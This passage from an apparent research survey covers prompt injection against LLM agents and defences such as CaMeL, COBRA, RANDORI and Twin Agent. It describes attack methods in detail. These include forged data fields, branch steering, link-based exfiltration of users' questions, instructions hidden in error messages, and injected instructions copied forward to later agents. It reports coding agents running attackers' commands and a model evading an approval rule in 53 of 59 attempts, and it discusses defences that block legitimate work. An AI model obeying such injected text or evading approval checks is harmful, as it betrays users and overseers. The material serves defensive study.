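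where *M* is the model and ‖ means "with the following text added". In a successful data injection, it behaves almost as if the text were trusted data:

*M*(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ *M*(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>)).

SQL injection also relies on imitated punctuation, but software can stop it by marking the attacker's punctuation as plain text, because a database parses its input exactly. This marking is less reliable with a language model, which interprets its input approximately. Six models from 2025 accepted forged fields in 31 to 43 percent of cases even though the tool had marked the punctuation this way. For web pages, the range was 33 to 100 percent.

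Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2, along with 935 instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7 percent of cases, depending on the defence, while the data injections succeeded far more often.

| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters incoming text | 50.0% |
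| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then hands the steps to separate agents | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the names of fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, No Policy | Separates the planner from the model that reads outside text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, Normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
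| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, Strict | Also tracks influence through the program's branches | 0.0% |

PromptGuard 2 flagged none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 and referred 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of those. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, so there was no departure from the task to detect.

These figures do not show displacement. Data injection succeeded about half the time on the undefended agent, so the weakness predates any added defence. Instruction injection succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time on the same agent, presumably because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to resist it. That training may give attackers a reason to switch to data injection, but the experiment did not include a version of the model without it for comparison.

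In CaMeL's No Policy setting, the forged record reaches the quarantined model but not the planner. The quarantined model extracts a false value from it, and the program uses that value because nothing records where it came from. The Normal setting adds the labels and policies, yet it stopped only two more attacks out of 108. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the untrusted label from values the quarantined model extracted from a tool's output, so the policies did not block them.

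The Strict setting also tracks implicit flows, in which untrusted data affects an action by determining which branch of the program runs. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from tracking branches, because the Normal setting had a bug and a repaired version might have stopped many of the same attacks.

Random field names stopped attackers from forging a particular field, because they could not guess its name. Attackers could still add a false transaction to a list that the agent was totalling. ROPE should resist a forged sender, because ordinary code reads the mail system's own stamp, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

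The attack also worked on real products. Forged page elements made three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click the wrong button, which could turn a request to summarise reviews into a purchase. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI) ran an attacker's command because it seemed to come from a project's maintainer. They also accepted a malicious code change, wrongly treating it as one they had already reviewed. Several products asked the user for confirmation, but their requests either gave too little detail or repeated the model's mistake. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the click attack because it gave page elements random names.

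### Small changes to the user's own task

Most benchmarks test whether an attacker can make an agent do something unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password during a payment. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes, using a language model to write injections that asked for nearly the correct result, but with an error or a harmful addition. In one banking task, the harmful version raised a recurring payment from 50 to 51. In a coding task, it deleted the project the user wanted to mark as a favourite.

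Each model faced three fixed attempts per case, none adapted to any model. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, the attacker tries only to change the answer, not to cause a harmful tool call.

| Model | Language tasks: unrelated target | Language tasks: incorrect target | Language tasks: harmful target | AgentDojo: unrelated target | AgentDojo: incorrect target | AgentDojo: harmful target |
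|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
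| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

All seven models were more vulnerable to changes close to the user's task, even Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection. But harmful changes succeeded less often than merely incorrect ones on every model. The models still seem to detect some danger even when the request looks relevant.

The AgentDojo columns are not strictly comparable. A nearby attack on a tool call counted as successful if the model made the call with the right details, while an unrelated attack had to pass the benchmark's own check, which often looks for a change in the simulated environment. The attacker's goals also differ between columns, and putting a wrong date in a meeting summary would not help an attacker who wants to steal something. As Gong and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that an attacker with a fixed goal would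 do better by staying close to the user's task.

### Attacks on the answer

A monitor that checks only tool calls cannot stop an attacker from making the agent give a false answer. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that repeats each of the agent's decisions with the commands in outside text weakened, and blocks any tool call the agent no longer makes. No static attack succeeded against it, and adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The paper explicitly excludes from its scope attacks that only change the agent's written answer, as the CaMeL paper did. It also excludes tasks in which the user lets a document that the attacker can edit decide what the agent does.

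False claims, like planted instructions, can lead an AI system to give false answers. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) considers AI systems that help investigators examine digital evidence. A detector such as Data Sentinel flags text that overrides a test instruction, so it does not flag a file that only contains a false claim.

Lies don't always work. The same paper cites an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Those models could check the code themselves, while the bill-paying assistant has no comparable way to check a forged notice about a new bank account.

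### Leaks that contain no secret text

*Silent Egress* (2026) shows that an agent can also leak private data through its network requests while its written answer looks harmless, so a check of the answer alone would miss the leak. A stricter check could inspect the requests too, but the agent's choice of which page to visit can still reveal information.

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built an attack that uses this principle. The attacker places a link on a page that the agent will read. The link leads to the attacker's own site, which offers several links on different topics. The agent opens the one most relevant to the user's question, and the next page offers narrower choices, so the attacker can narrow down the topic without the agent ever sending the question itself. A choice among *k* links reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so six choices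 among four links each could distinguish 4,096 topics.

The study tested four agents on 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 turns of longer conversations. It scored the attack by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of recovered concepts that were correct with the share of true concepts that were recovered. The attack scored 0.89 for users' questions and 0.80 for their personal profiles, and needed only about six probes per question. Four defences, including spotlighting and FIDES, changed these scores by less than 0.03. The FIDES result is unsurprising because its proof leaves out implicit flows.

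Liang and colleagues also designed a defence for this route. The agent's software downloads a fixed number of pages regardless of the user's question, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. The score for questions fell to 0.39, so the attacker still learned something.

CaMeL has similar gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a program that fetches a harmless page as many times as some secret number, which the page's owner can then read from his access log. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a less obvious leak. Suppose a program starts with two public flags, both true, and then does the following:

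1. If the user's balance is above £10,000, it sets the first flag to false.
2. If the first flag is still true, it sets the second flag to false.
3. If the second flag is still true, it sends an email.

When the balance is high, step 2 changes nothing. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it in a branch that depends on a secret, so the second flag stays public and the email goes out. The recipient learns that the balance is above £10,000. An attacker cannot simply supply this program, because CaMeL's planner writes the code before reading any outside text.

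The other leak comes from the software that reruns failed programs, because CaMeL does not track that software. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one yes-or-no fact. If the secret is a balance, twenty runs could distinguish about a million possible values. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that it prevents hidden information flows, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. In AgentDojo's banking suite, only two of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded.

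### Steering an agent through its own plan

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen cannot follow a simple list of steps, because nobody knows in advance what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page. An attacker cannot add an action to the program, but can influence which branch runs. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and visit the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and neither of the two cross-checks they tried reliably stopped it.

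*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an agent a fixed plan did little against branch steering and related attacks, which succeeded in 65 of 74 cases, compared with 67 against an ordinary agent. The fixed plan did stop all 51 attacks from another benchmark, in which the attacker tried to introduce new actions.

COBRA attaches limits to each branch of the agent's plan, and ordinary software then checks the web requests that the agent's clicks produce. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded, but COBRA's designers also built that benchmark, and they designed each part around a protection that COBRA has.

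A test on outside attacks shows more clearly what each limit removes. When COBRA restricted only which websites the agent could contact, it blocked all five attacks that used another site, but all 14 attacks within the permitted site succeeded. When it also restricted which operations the agent could perform on that site, it blocked all 19. COBRA has no rule that could stop two further attacks, which relied on the meaning of text the agent was allowed to post.

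### Tool descriptions, coding workflows and other agents

Privilege separation usually treats tool descriptions as trusted, because the planner must read them before writing a plan. Many tools now come from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to services, and a malicious company can plant instructions in a description. Zingrillo and colleagues ran 1,223 such attacks. In 1,210 of them, the instructions changed which tool the agent called or what it sent, and COBRA blocked them all. In the other 13, the harmful call looked identical to the legitimate one, and the damage happened on the company's server, where COBRA could not detect it.

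Attackers can also reach coding agents through error messages, which the agents need to read to fix faulty software. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a service that the victim's program uses and puts instructions in the service's error messages. Across ten harmful actions and five models, the attack succeeded in 94.8 percent of 3,000 trials on a simple research agent. It succeeded in 61.3 percent of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7 percent on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

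Fu and colleagues also tested the same instructions through different routes. On GPT-5.4-mini, the instructions succeeded 8.9 percent of the time in a document, 35.6 percent in a log file and 93.3 percent in a live error message. A defence that only made agents suspicious of documents would leave the much more effective error-message route open. But far fewer attackers can use that route, because it requires control of a service the victim depends on.

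Codex and Claude Code almost never carried out three of the ten actions. Describing the same actions in milder language raised the success rate from at most 13 percent to between 33 and 73 percent, so the attacker could keep the same route and change only the wording.

An attack can also outlast the session it began in. Fu and colleagues had a hijacked agent copy the attacker's instructions into a new test file, where the next agent would find them. The instructions passed through five agents in a row on each of the three models tested, although the agents shared no conversation history. Any memory written in one session and read in another could carry an attack the same way.

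Attackers can also exploit the handovers between agents, even when CaMeL protects each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this opening was small in their tests, and that running CaMeL in each agent stopped all five trials of a known attack that depends on hijacking one particular agent.

### Are the remaining routes as damaging?

Attackers still have other routes when one is closed. Even COBRA does not cover free text or hidden effects on servers. But the number of open routes is a poor guide to how much harm attackers can do through them.

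If *d*(*a*) is the damage done by action *a*, the worst an attacker can do during user task *u* is

max<sub>*a* in *R*(*u*)</sub> *d*(*a*).

Closing a route lowers this figure only if no other route leads to an equally damaging action. Filters and safety training leave the agent's authority unchanged, so an attacker can still trigger the same action by another route. Data injection made coding agents run an attacker's commands, which is about as harmful as anything instruction injection could do. Limiting the agent's authority blocks the action whichever route the attacker takes, provided every route passes through the monitor.

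Foerster and colleagues argue that even an imperfect limit helps, because attackers can use only the actions already in the plan, and attacks are harder when they require more false readings at once. One false reading may be enough to exploit a routine step such as closing a cookie notice, while redirecting a transfer could require several that fit together. This is plausible, but the later benchmark suggests that restricting attackers to planned actions does not necessarily make attacks rare or mild. Its tasks include bank transfers and changes to the dose of a medicine, and the fixed plan stopped very few of the attacks. A plan protects the user only to the extent that its branches and the details of each action are safe.

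The side channels give an attacker less information. Liang and colleagues' attacker learns what a user is asking about, which could be serious if the question concerns an illness, but does not get the user's files. Leaking a long document one yes-or-no answer at a time would take a very large number of requests, so a limit on requests would stop it.

The routes that remain open may not serve an attacker's purpose. If the bill-paying assistant can pay only verified accounts, a vandal can still cause an overpayment to the electricity company, but a thief gains nothing from it. The thief may give up, or may choose a victim with a weaker assistant, which protects the user but may not reduce total harm. Nobody has measured how often this happens with agents. Most of the injections that Google and Khodayari et al. found on the web were crude, so many attackers may not yet have had a reason to change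 their methods.

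## How much useful work do mitigations cost?

A low attack success rate can mean that the attacker has failed, or only that the agent has stopped working. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two defended agents on the same small set of tasks. One had a gate that allowed risky calls only after the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, plus rules that limited each call's arguments. The other had a warning in its prompt and a keyword filter. No attack succeeded against either agent, but the one with the gate completed all 20 harmless tasks and the one with the warning completed none. The warning caused the failures, since an agent with only the keyword filter also completed all 20.

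Yin wrote both the tasks and the defences, but larger benchmarks show the same problem. Dhouib and colleagues point out that a model can reach a low attack success rate by calling fewer tools or ending its runs early, which gives attacks fewer chances to work.

### CaMeL on two benchmarks

CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that their system, which sets its plan before reading any outside text, completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a new benchmark, where it completed none of the tasks.

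The difference comes mainly from the tasks. A typical AgentDojo request is to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money, so fixing the plan at the start doesn't stop it from completing the task. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to replan after reading something. Forbidding replanning therefore loses a defence at most those six tasks, while the defence gets full credit for blocking every attack that would have needed an extra step. *Trident* (2026) counts 20 of the 97 tasks as dependent on data, presumably by a looser definition, but that is still a small minority.

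Later runs on AgentDojo also fell well short of 77 percent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 30.9 percent of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the undefended agent completed 61.9 percent. They cut the number of times CaMeL may retry a faulty program from ten to three, but they note that the original paper reported only about 35 percent. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands tested CaMeL on the banking suite with GPT-5.2. It completed 67 percent of the runs with its policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. CaMeL's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well the model writes programs and on which policies are in force.

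### What AgentDyn tests

Li and colleagues wrote 60 open-ended tasks by hand, 20 each for shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They paired these with 28 injection tasks to make 560 attack cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

Every task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one instruction it finds in outside text. For example, when the agent tries to transfer more than $500, the bank emails a one-time password that the agent has to find and enter. GitHub may refuse an upload until the agent has downloaded the latest changes. Such helpful instructions are rare in AgentDojo.

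Li and colleagues tested ten defences with AgentDojo's standard attack text. The table shows the results on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures, which they don't report themselves. It divides attack success by utility under attack to give the number of successful attacks for each task the user completed.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Attack success ÷ utility under attack |
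|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% | 0.68 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.33% | 56.13% | 31.17% | 0.56 |
| Spotlighting | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% | 0.53 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% | 1.31 |
| PIGuard | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% | 1.14 |
| Protect AI | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% | 1.52 |
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% | 0.17 |
| Tool filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% | 0.86 |
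| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% | 0.29 |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% | 0.03 |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | undefined |

A defence that refused a random share of all requests without reading them would reduce the user's successes and the attacker's in the same proportion, leaving the ratio at 0.68. If it refused 97 percent of requests, attack success would be 1.1 percent and utility under attack 1.7 percent, which is close to PIGuard's result. PIGuard cut attack success by a factor of 23 and useful work by a factor of 38, so it seems to have blocked user and attacker alike. DRIFT cut attack success by a factor of about 46 and useful work by about half.

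The defences reduced useful work for different reasons. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but during an attack it discarded the tool's whole output, including what the user needed. The tool filter blocked tools that seemed unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent had difficulty setting permissions for a larger collection of tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT also plans in advance, but it can approve some departures from the plan.

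Meta SecAlign had the second-best balance, behind DRIFT, and kept far more utility than DRIFT did. Part of that result is hard to interpret, because the Llama model it came from completed only 10 percent of the tasks even without attacks, and training to resist injections would not by itself explain a rise to 55 percent.

The ratios rest on small counts. PIGuard's ratio comes from about nine successful attacks and eight completed tasks, and DRIFT's from about five successful attacks. A few more or fewer successes would change both ratios considerably, though not enough to close the gap between them. The attack was also static. When Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to revise the attacks on AgentDyn, the success rate against DRIFT rose from 3.2 to 7.4 percent on GPT-4o-mini and from 7.1 to 28.5 percent on Qwen3-235B.

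Two features of the test may also have affected the comparison. Because the agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, Li and colleagues told them all to finish without asking, which may disadvantage defences that rely on asking. Some of AgentDyn's designers had also worked on DRIFT, although some had worked on PIGuard too.

The pattern holds on a newer model. *ActGuard* (2026) ran AgentDyn on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tool filter cut attack success from 51.1 to 5.9 percent and utility under attack from 35.4 to 5.4 percent. Protect AI's detector cut them to 1.4 and 0.9 percent. The ratio of attack success to utility under attack was 1.4 without a defence, 1.1 with the tool filter and 1.6 with the detector, so neither defence was much more selective than random refusal. The agent with the tool filter used about a twentieth as many tokens as the undefended agent, mostly because it gave up early.

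A crude filter helps even less on models that already resist the standard attack. With no attack and no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72 percent of AgentDyn's tasks, and adding the PIGuard filter lowered this to 13 percent. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded 0.9 percent of the time, and attacks that Li and colleagues designed for AgentDyn's scenarios succeeded 3 percent of the time. There was therefore some risk left to remove, but not enough to justify completing so many fewer tasks for most uses.

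### When is the loss worth accepting?

*Kairos* (2026) combines security and utility in one number, net resilient performance, which multiplies clean utility by the share of attacks that fail. With AgentDyn's GPT-4o figures, the undefended agent would score 33 and DRIFT would score 30, even though DRIFT stops nearly all the attacks. The score counts a successful attack as a small loss of useful work, but a theft can do far more harm than an unfinished task.

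A break-even calculation makes that judgement explicit. Let π be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and let *k* be the damage from one successful attack, measured in completed tasks of equal value. On the same GPT-4o figures, adding DRIFT is worthwhile when

0.370 π*k* > 0.233 (1 − π) + 0.284 π.

The left side is the damage prevented and the right side is the work lost. If one task in a hundred contains an attack, the two sides are equal when an attack does as much damage as about 63 completed tasks are worth. If the rate is one in a thousand, the figure is about 630. An attack on an agent that moves money could easily do either amount of damage, while an attack on one that looks up restaurant reviews probably would not. The calculation uses static attacks, so stronger attacks would change the result.

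### Recovering the lost work

RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues built on their LLMbda calculus, allows exceptions to the rule that payment details must not come from outside text. While writing its program, before reading any outside text, the model may mark a value for endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. An agent would need such an exception to look up a friend's payment details on his website and send him $50.

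RANDORI also has a practice phase, in which it tries each program on simulated tools until the program works. It runs programs on the real account only after this phase, because they often fail at first and an error message from a live run can contain an attacker's text.

Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75 percent of the runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Removing endorsement lowered RANDORI's score from 75 to 62.5 percent on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent on MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are around 20 points because there were only 16 tasks. RANDORI also implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so looser rules may explain part of its lead.

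ROPE makes narrower exceptions, which depend on where a value came from. With GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 36.7 percent of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7 percent for the undefended agent and 18.3 percent for one using DRIFT. Ma and colleagues then replaced ROPE's task-specific rules with fixed ones. Requiring every value to come from the request cut utility to 18.3 percent. Accepting any value in the environment gave 35 percent utility but let 30.6 percent of attacks succeed. ROPE's task-specific rules gave about the same utility as the loosest fixed ones, but only 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded. Much of the utility loss that seemed necessary for security therefore came from rules that fit the tasks badly.

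A restriction that doesn't suit the task can cause harm even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to send a colleague her SSH keys, which control access to computers. The colleague's address was in the user's inbox, but a defence called PFI hid it from the planner because it came from untrusted text. The planner generated a plausible but false address and sent the keys there.

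Twin Agent lets the agent change its plan freely but limits how much outside text can tell it. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions. A Safe Agent acts, but it sees only trusted text and a short hint from the Explore Agent before each step. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing. The aim is to choose a hint *H* that minimises

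*D*( π<sub>s</sub>(*T*, *H*, *I*), π(*T*, *U*, *I*) ), where *H* is at most *b* characters long.

Here *T* is the trusted text, *U* is the untrusted text and *I* is the history. The function π gives the undefended agent's next action, π<sub>s</sub> gives the Safe Agent's, and *D* measures how far apart the two actions are. In practice, Hu and colleagues simply prompt the Explore Agent to write a useful hint, and a detector screens the hint.

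The undefended GPT-5.2 agent fixed 61.2 percent of 232 software bugs whose reports contained an injection, and it followed 97 percent of the injections. Twin Agent, limited to 100 characters per hint, fixed 62.5 percent of the bugs and followed none of the injections, at about twice the cost. On AgentDojo, it roughly matched the undefended agent's overall utility, although utility in the Slack suite fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent.

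But a 100-character hint is long enough to name a file and ask for its deletion. In an adaptive test, Hu and colleagues planted instructions telling the Explore Agent to pass on a prepared hint, and when tested alone it always passed the hint on. In full runs, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 cases. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five further runs each, so chance played a part, but an attacker can keep trying by filing more bug reports. Longer hints raised both utility and attack success. Twin Agent recovers useful work by accepting a statistical limit on attacks instead of the firm one that CaMeL's policies provide.

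Training can also preserve an agent's ability to do open-ended work, because it leaves the agent free to choose its next step. In *SecPO* (2026), an adversarially trained Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, as many as the undefended model.

Another approach comes from accounting, where separation of duties means that nobody may both propose and approve a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, and an executor runs the exact bytes the gate approved. Each approval works only once, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards.

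In Jing's 313-case benchmark, the defense system reduced the success rate of harmful actions from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. The operating system's sandbox accounted for the final drop from 30.8 to 7.7 percent. The defense system also refused 11.1 percent of legitimate actions, a figure Jing corrected from 20.4 percent after reviewing the cases one by one. In a separate sample, telling Claude Opus 5 to seek approval before dangerous actions stopped only one of 30 legitimate actions, but the model allowed 53 of 59 attempts to evade the rule.

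### Counting approvals instead of failures

When a policy blocks a call, the agent can ask the user instead of giving up. Most benchmarks count the task as failed at that point. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that this makes the usual comparison unfair because it requires the defended agent to work without human help. Products without such policies often ask the user to approve every consequential action.

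The paper proposes two measures. If *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of calls in task *i* that need approval, then

approval load = Σ<sub>*i* completed</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, and

TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks completed with *v*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *k*.

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes entirely on its own.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average over the whole benchmark and finished 24.3 percent of tasks without asking for any. Adding labels and policies to that agent cut the approvals to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed. FIDES needed 18.8 approvals and finished 50.1 percent of tasks without any. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them, finished 59.1 percent without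 any. By this measure, a firm limit on authority can save the user work, because the software doesn't have to ask about calls it can prove are safe.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement of the email replaces ten approvals, but a single careless reading could also authorise ten harmful actions. The measures assume that users approve legitimate calls and reject malicious ones, but Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations of tired reviewers give reason to doubt this.

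Hiding attacks from the planner can also help the agent complete more tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of browser agents under attack, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and completed 58 percent of the Reddit tasks with o3-mini, compared with 25 percent for the ordinary agent, which the injections often confused. WASP suits this design because its tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, don't require the planner to read what strangers have written.

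### Tasks that tell the agent to follow a document

In one AgentDojo banking task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Completing the task and carrying out an attack are then the same kind of act, because both involve following instructions in the file.

Several systems fail on the same cases. Both attacks that succeeded against RANDORI replaced a file's contents with a malicious payment request, and the agent paid because the user had told it to follow the file's payment instructions. RANDORI without endorsement blocked the attack, but it also could not do the genuine task. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two attacks that succeeded in the CaMeL designers' own tests was this same case, which the designers placed outside their threat model.

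The other was a travel task in which the agent quoted hotel reviews to the user, including one that the attacker had written to promote a hotel. The same problem caused the only successful attack on TACIT, an agent that restricts data flows through its programming language, and one of the two successful attacks that the FIDES paper discounted. A similar travel case accounted for 23 of the 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE. Quoting reviews is part of the task, so AgentDojo's check may count some correct answers as successful attacks.

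With CaMeL's policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so that the program could carry out instructions in a file the planner had not seen. This made the agent flexible again, but it also let the attacker choose which tools ran, and two attacks succeeded that a fixed plan would normally have stopped.

Tasks of this kind make defences hard to compare. He et al. argue that existing benchmarks favour one design or another. In some tasks, planning in advance prevents the injection from having any effect, and in others it prevents the agent from getting information it needs. In a fair test, both the useful work and the attack would depend on outside text, and the scoring would distinguish using that text from obeying the attacker. *Trident*'s benchmark, ReplanInject, is closer to such a test. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on the content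 that carries the injection, and some injections continue that content in its author's voice.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

For some tasks, a mitigation can't reduce attacks without also reducing useful work, given what the agent can check. Suppose *g* is a genuine bill and *f* a forgery, and let *e*(·) be all the evidence the system has about a bill, including its origin and how it fits the user's request. If the evidence is the same for both, so that *e*(*g*) = *e*(*f*), then under any rule based on that evidence the system pays both with the same probability *p*. The agent's utility on genuine bills and the attacker's success rate on forged ones both equal *p*, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount.

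Ma and colleagues' analysis of ROPE's failures suggests how common such tasks are. With no attack present, ROPE's agents failed 215 of 411 task runs across AgentDojo and AgentDyn. ROPE had refused nothing in 119 of the failed runs, and 100 of those also failed when the agent ran without a defence. In the other 96, ROPE had refused a call. In 83 of these, the value the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. In ten, the agent had reworded a phrase that had to match exactly, and in three, a rule was stricter than the task required.

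Better engineering could fix the last 13. The 83 are about a fifth of all runs, and a better model or better rules would not help with them unless the system also had more evidence. AgentDyn's benchmark tasks are difficult in this way by design, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

But the evidence can be improved. If an electricity company signed its bills and the software passed on both the text and the verified signature, *e*(*g*) and *e*(*f*) would differ, and ROPE could pay the genuine bill and refuse the forgery.

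## Does making attacks harder to find reduce harm?

Filters and safety training don't change what an agent is allowed to do, and some tasks require the agent to act on text that an attacker could have written. In these cases, a mitigation can at most make successful attacks rarer. How much that helps depends largely on how often the attacker can try again.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

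If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a defence stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. When the chance of success per try, *p*, is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* tries for an even chance of at least one success, which is 69 tries at 1 percent and 693 at 0.1 percent. Cutting *p* tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, but an attacker who never gives up will eventually succeed if *p* is above zero.

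Real results don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100.

Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding environments, but they come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark of tool use built by the security firm Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attempts. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 10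 percent with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7 and 17.5 percent.

The formula overshoots because it treats all cases as equally hard. If case *i* of *n* has its own success rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the average after *k* attempts is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> ],

which is never higher than the formula gives for the average *p*. Easy cases fall early, and further attempts on them add nothing.

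The ART figures almost exactly match a simple model in which attacks never succeed in 37 percent of cases, and each attempt on the rest has about a 7.5 percent chance of success. This model gives success rates of 4.7, 34 and 63 percent after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. But three figures are too few to show that attacks on the resistant cases can never succeed. The model would fit about as well if one in 10,000 attempts on them succeeded. Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would do better than these tests suggest.

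### Results for newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 replaced ART with Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark because recent Claude models had scored near the maximum on ART. The IPI benchmark has 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from the same series of competitions. The last column of the table applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt or average rate.

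| Model | Test | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Shade, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
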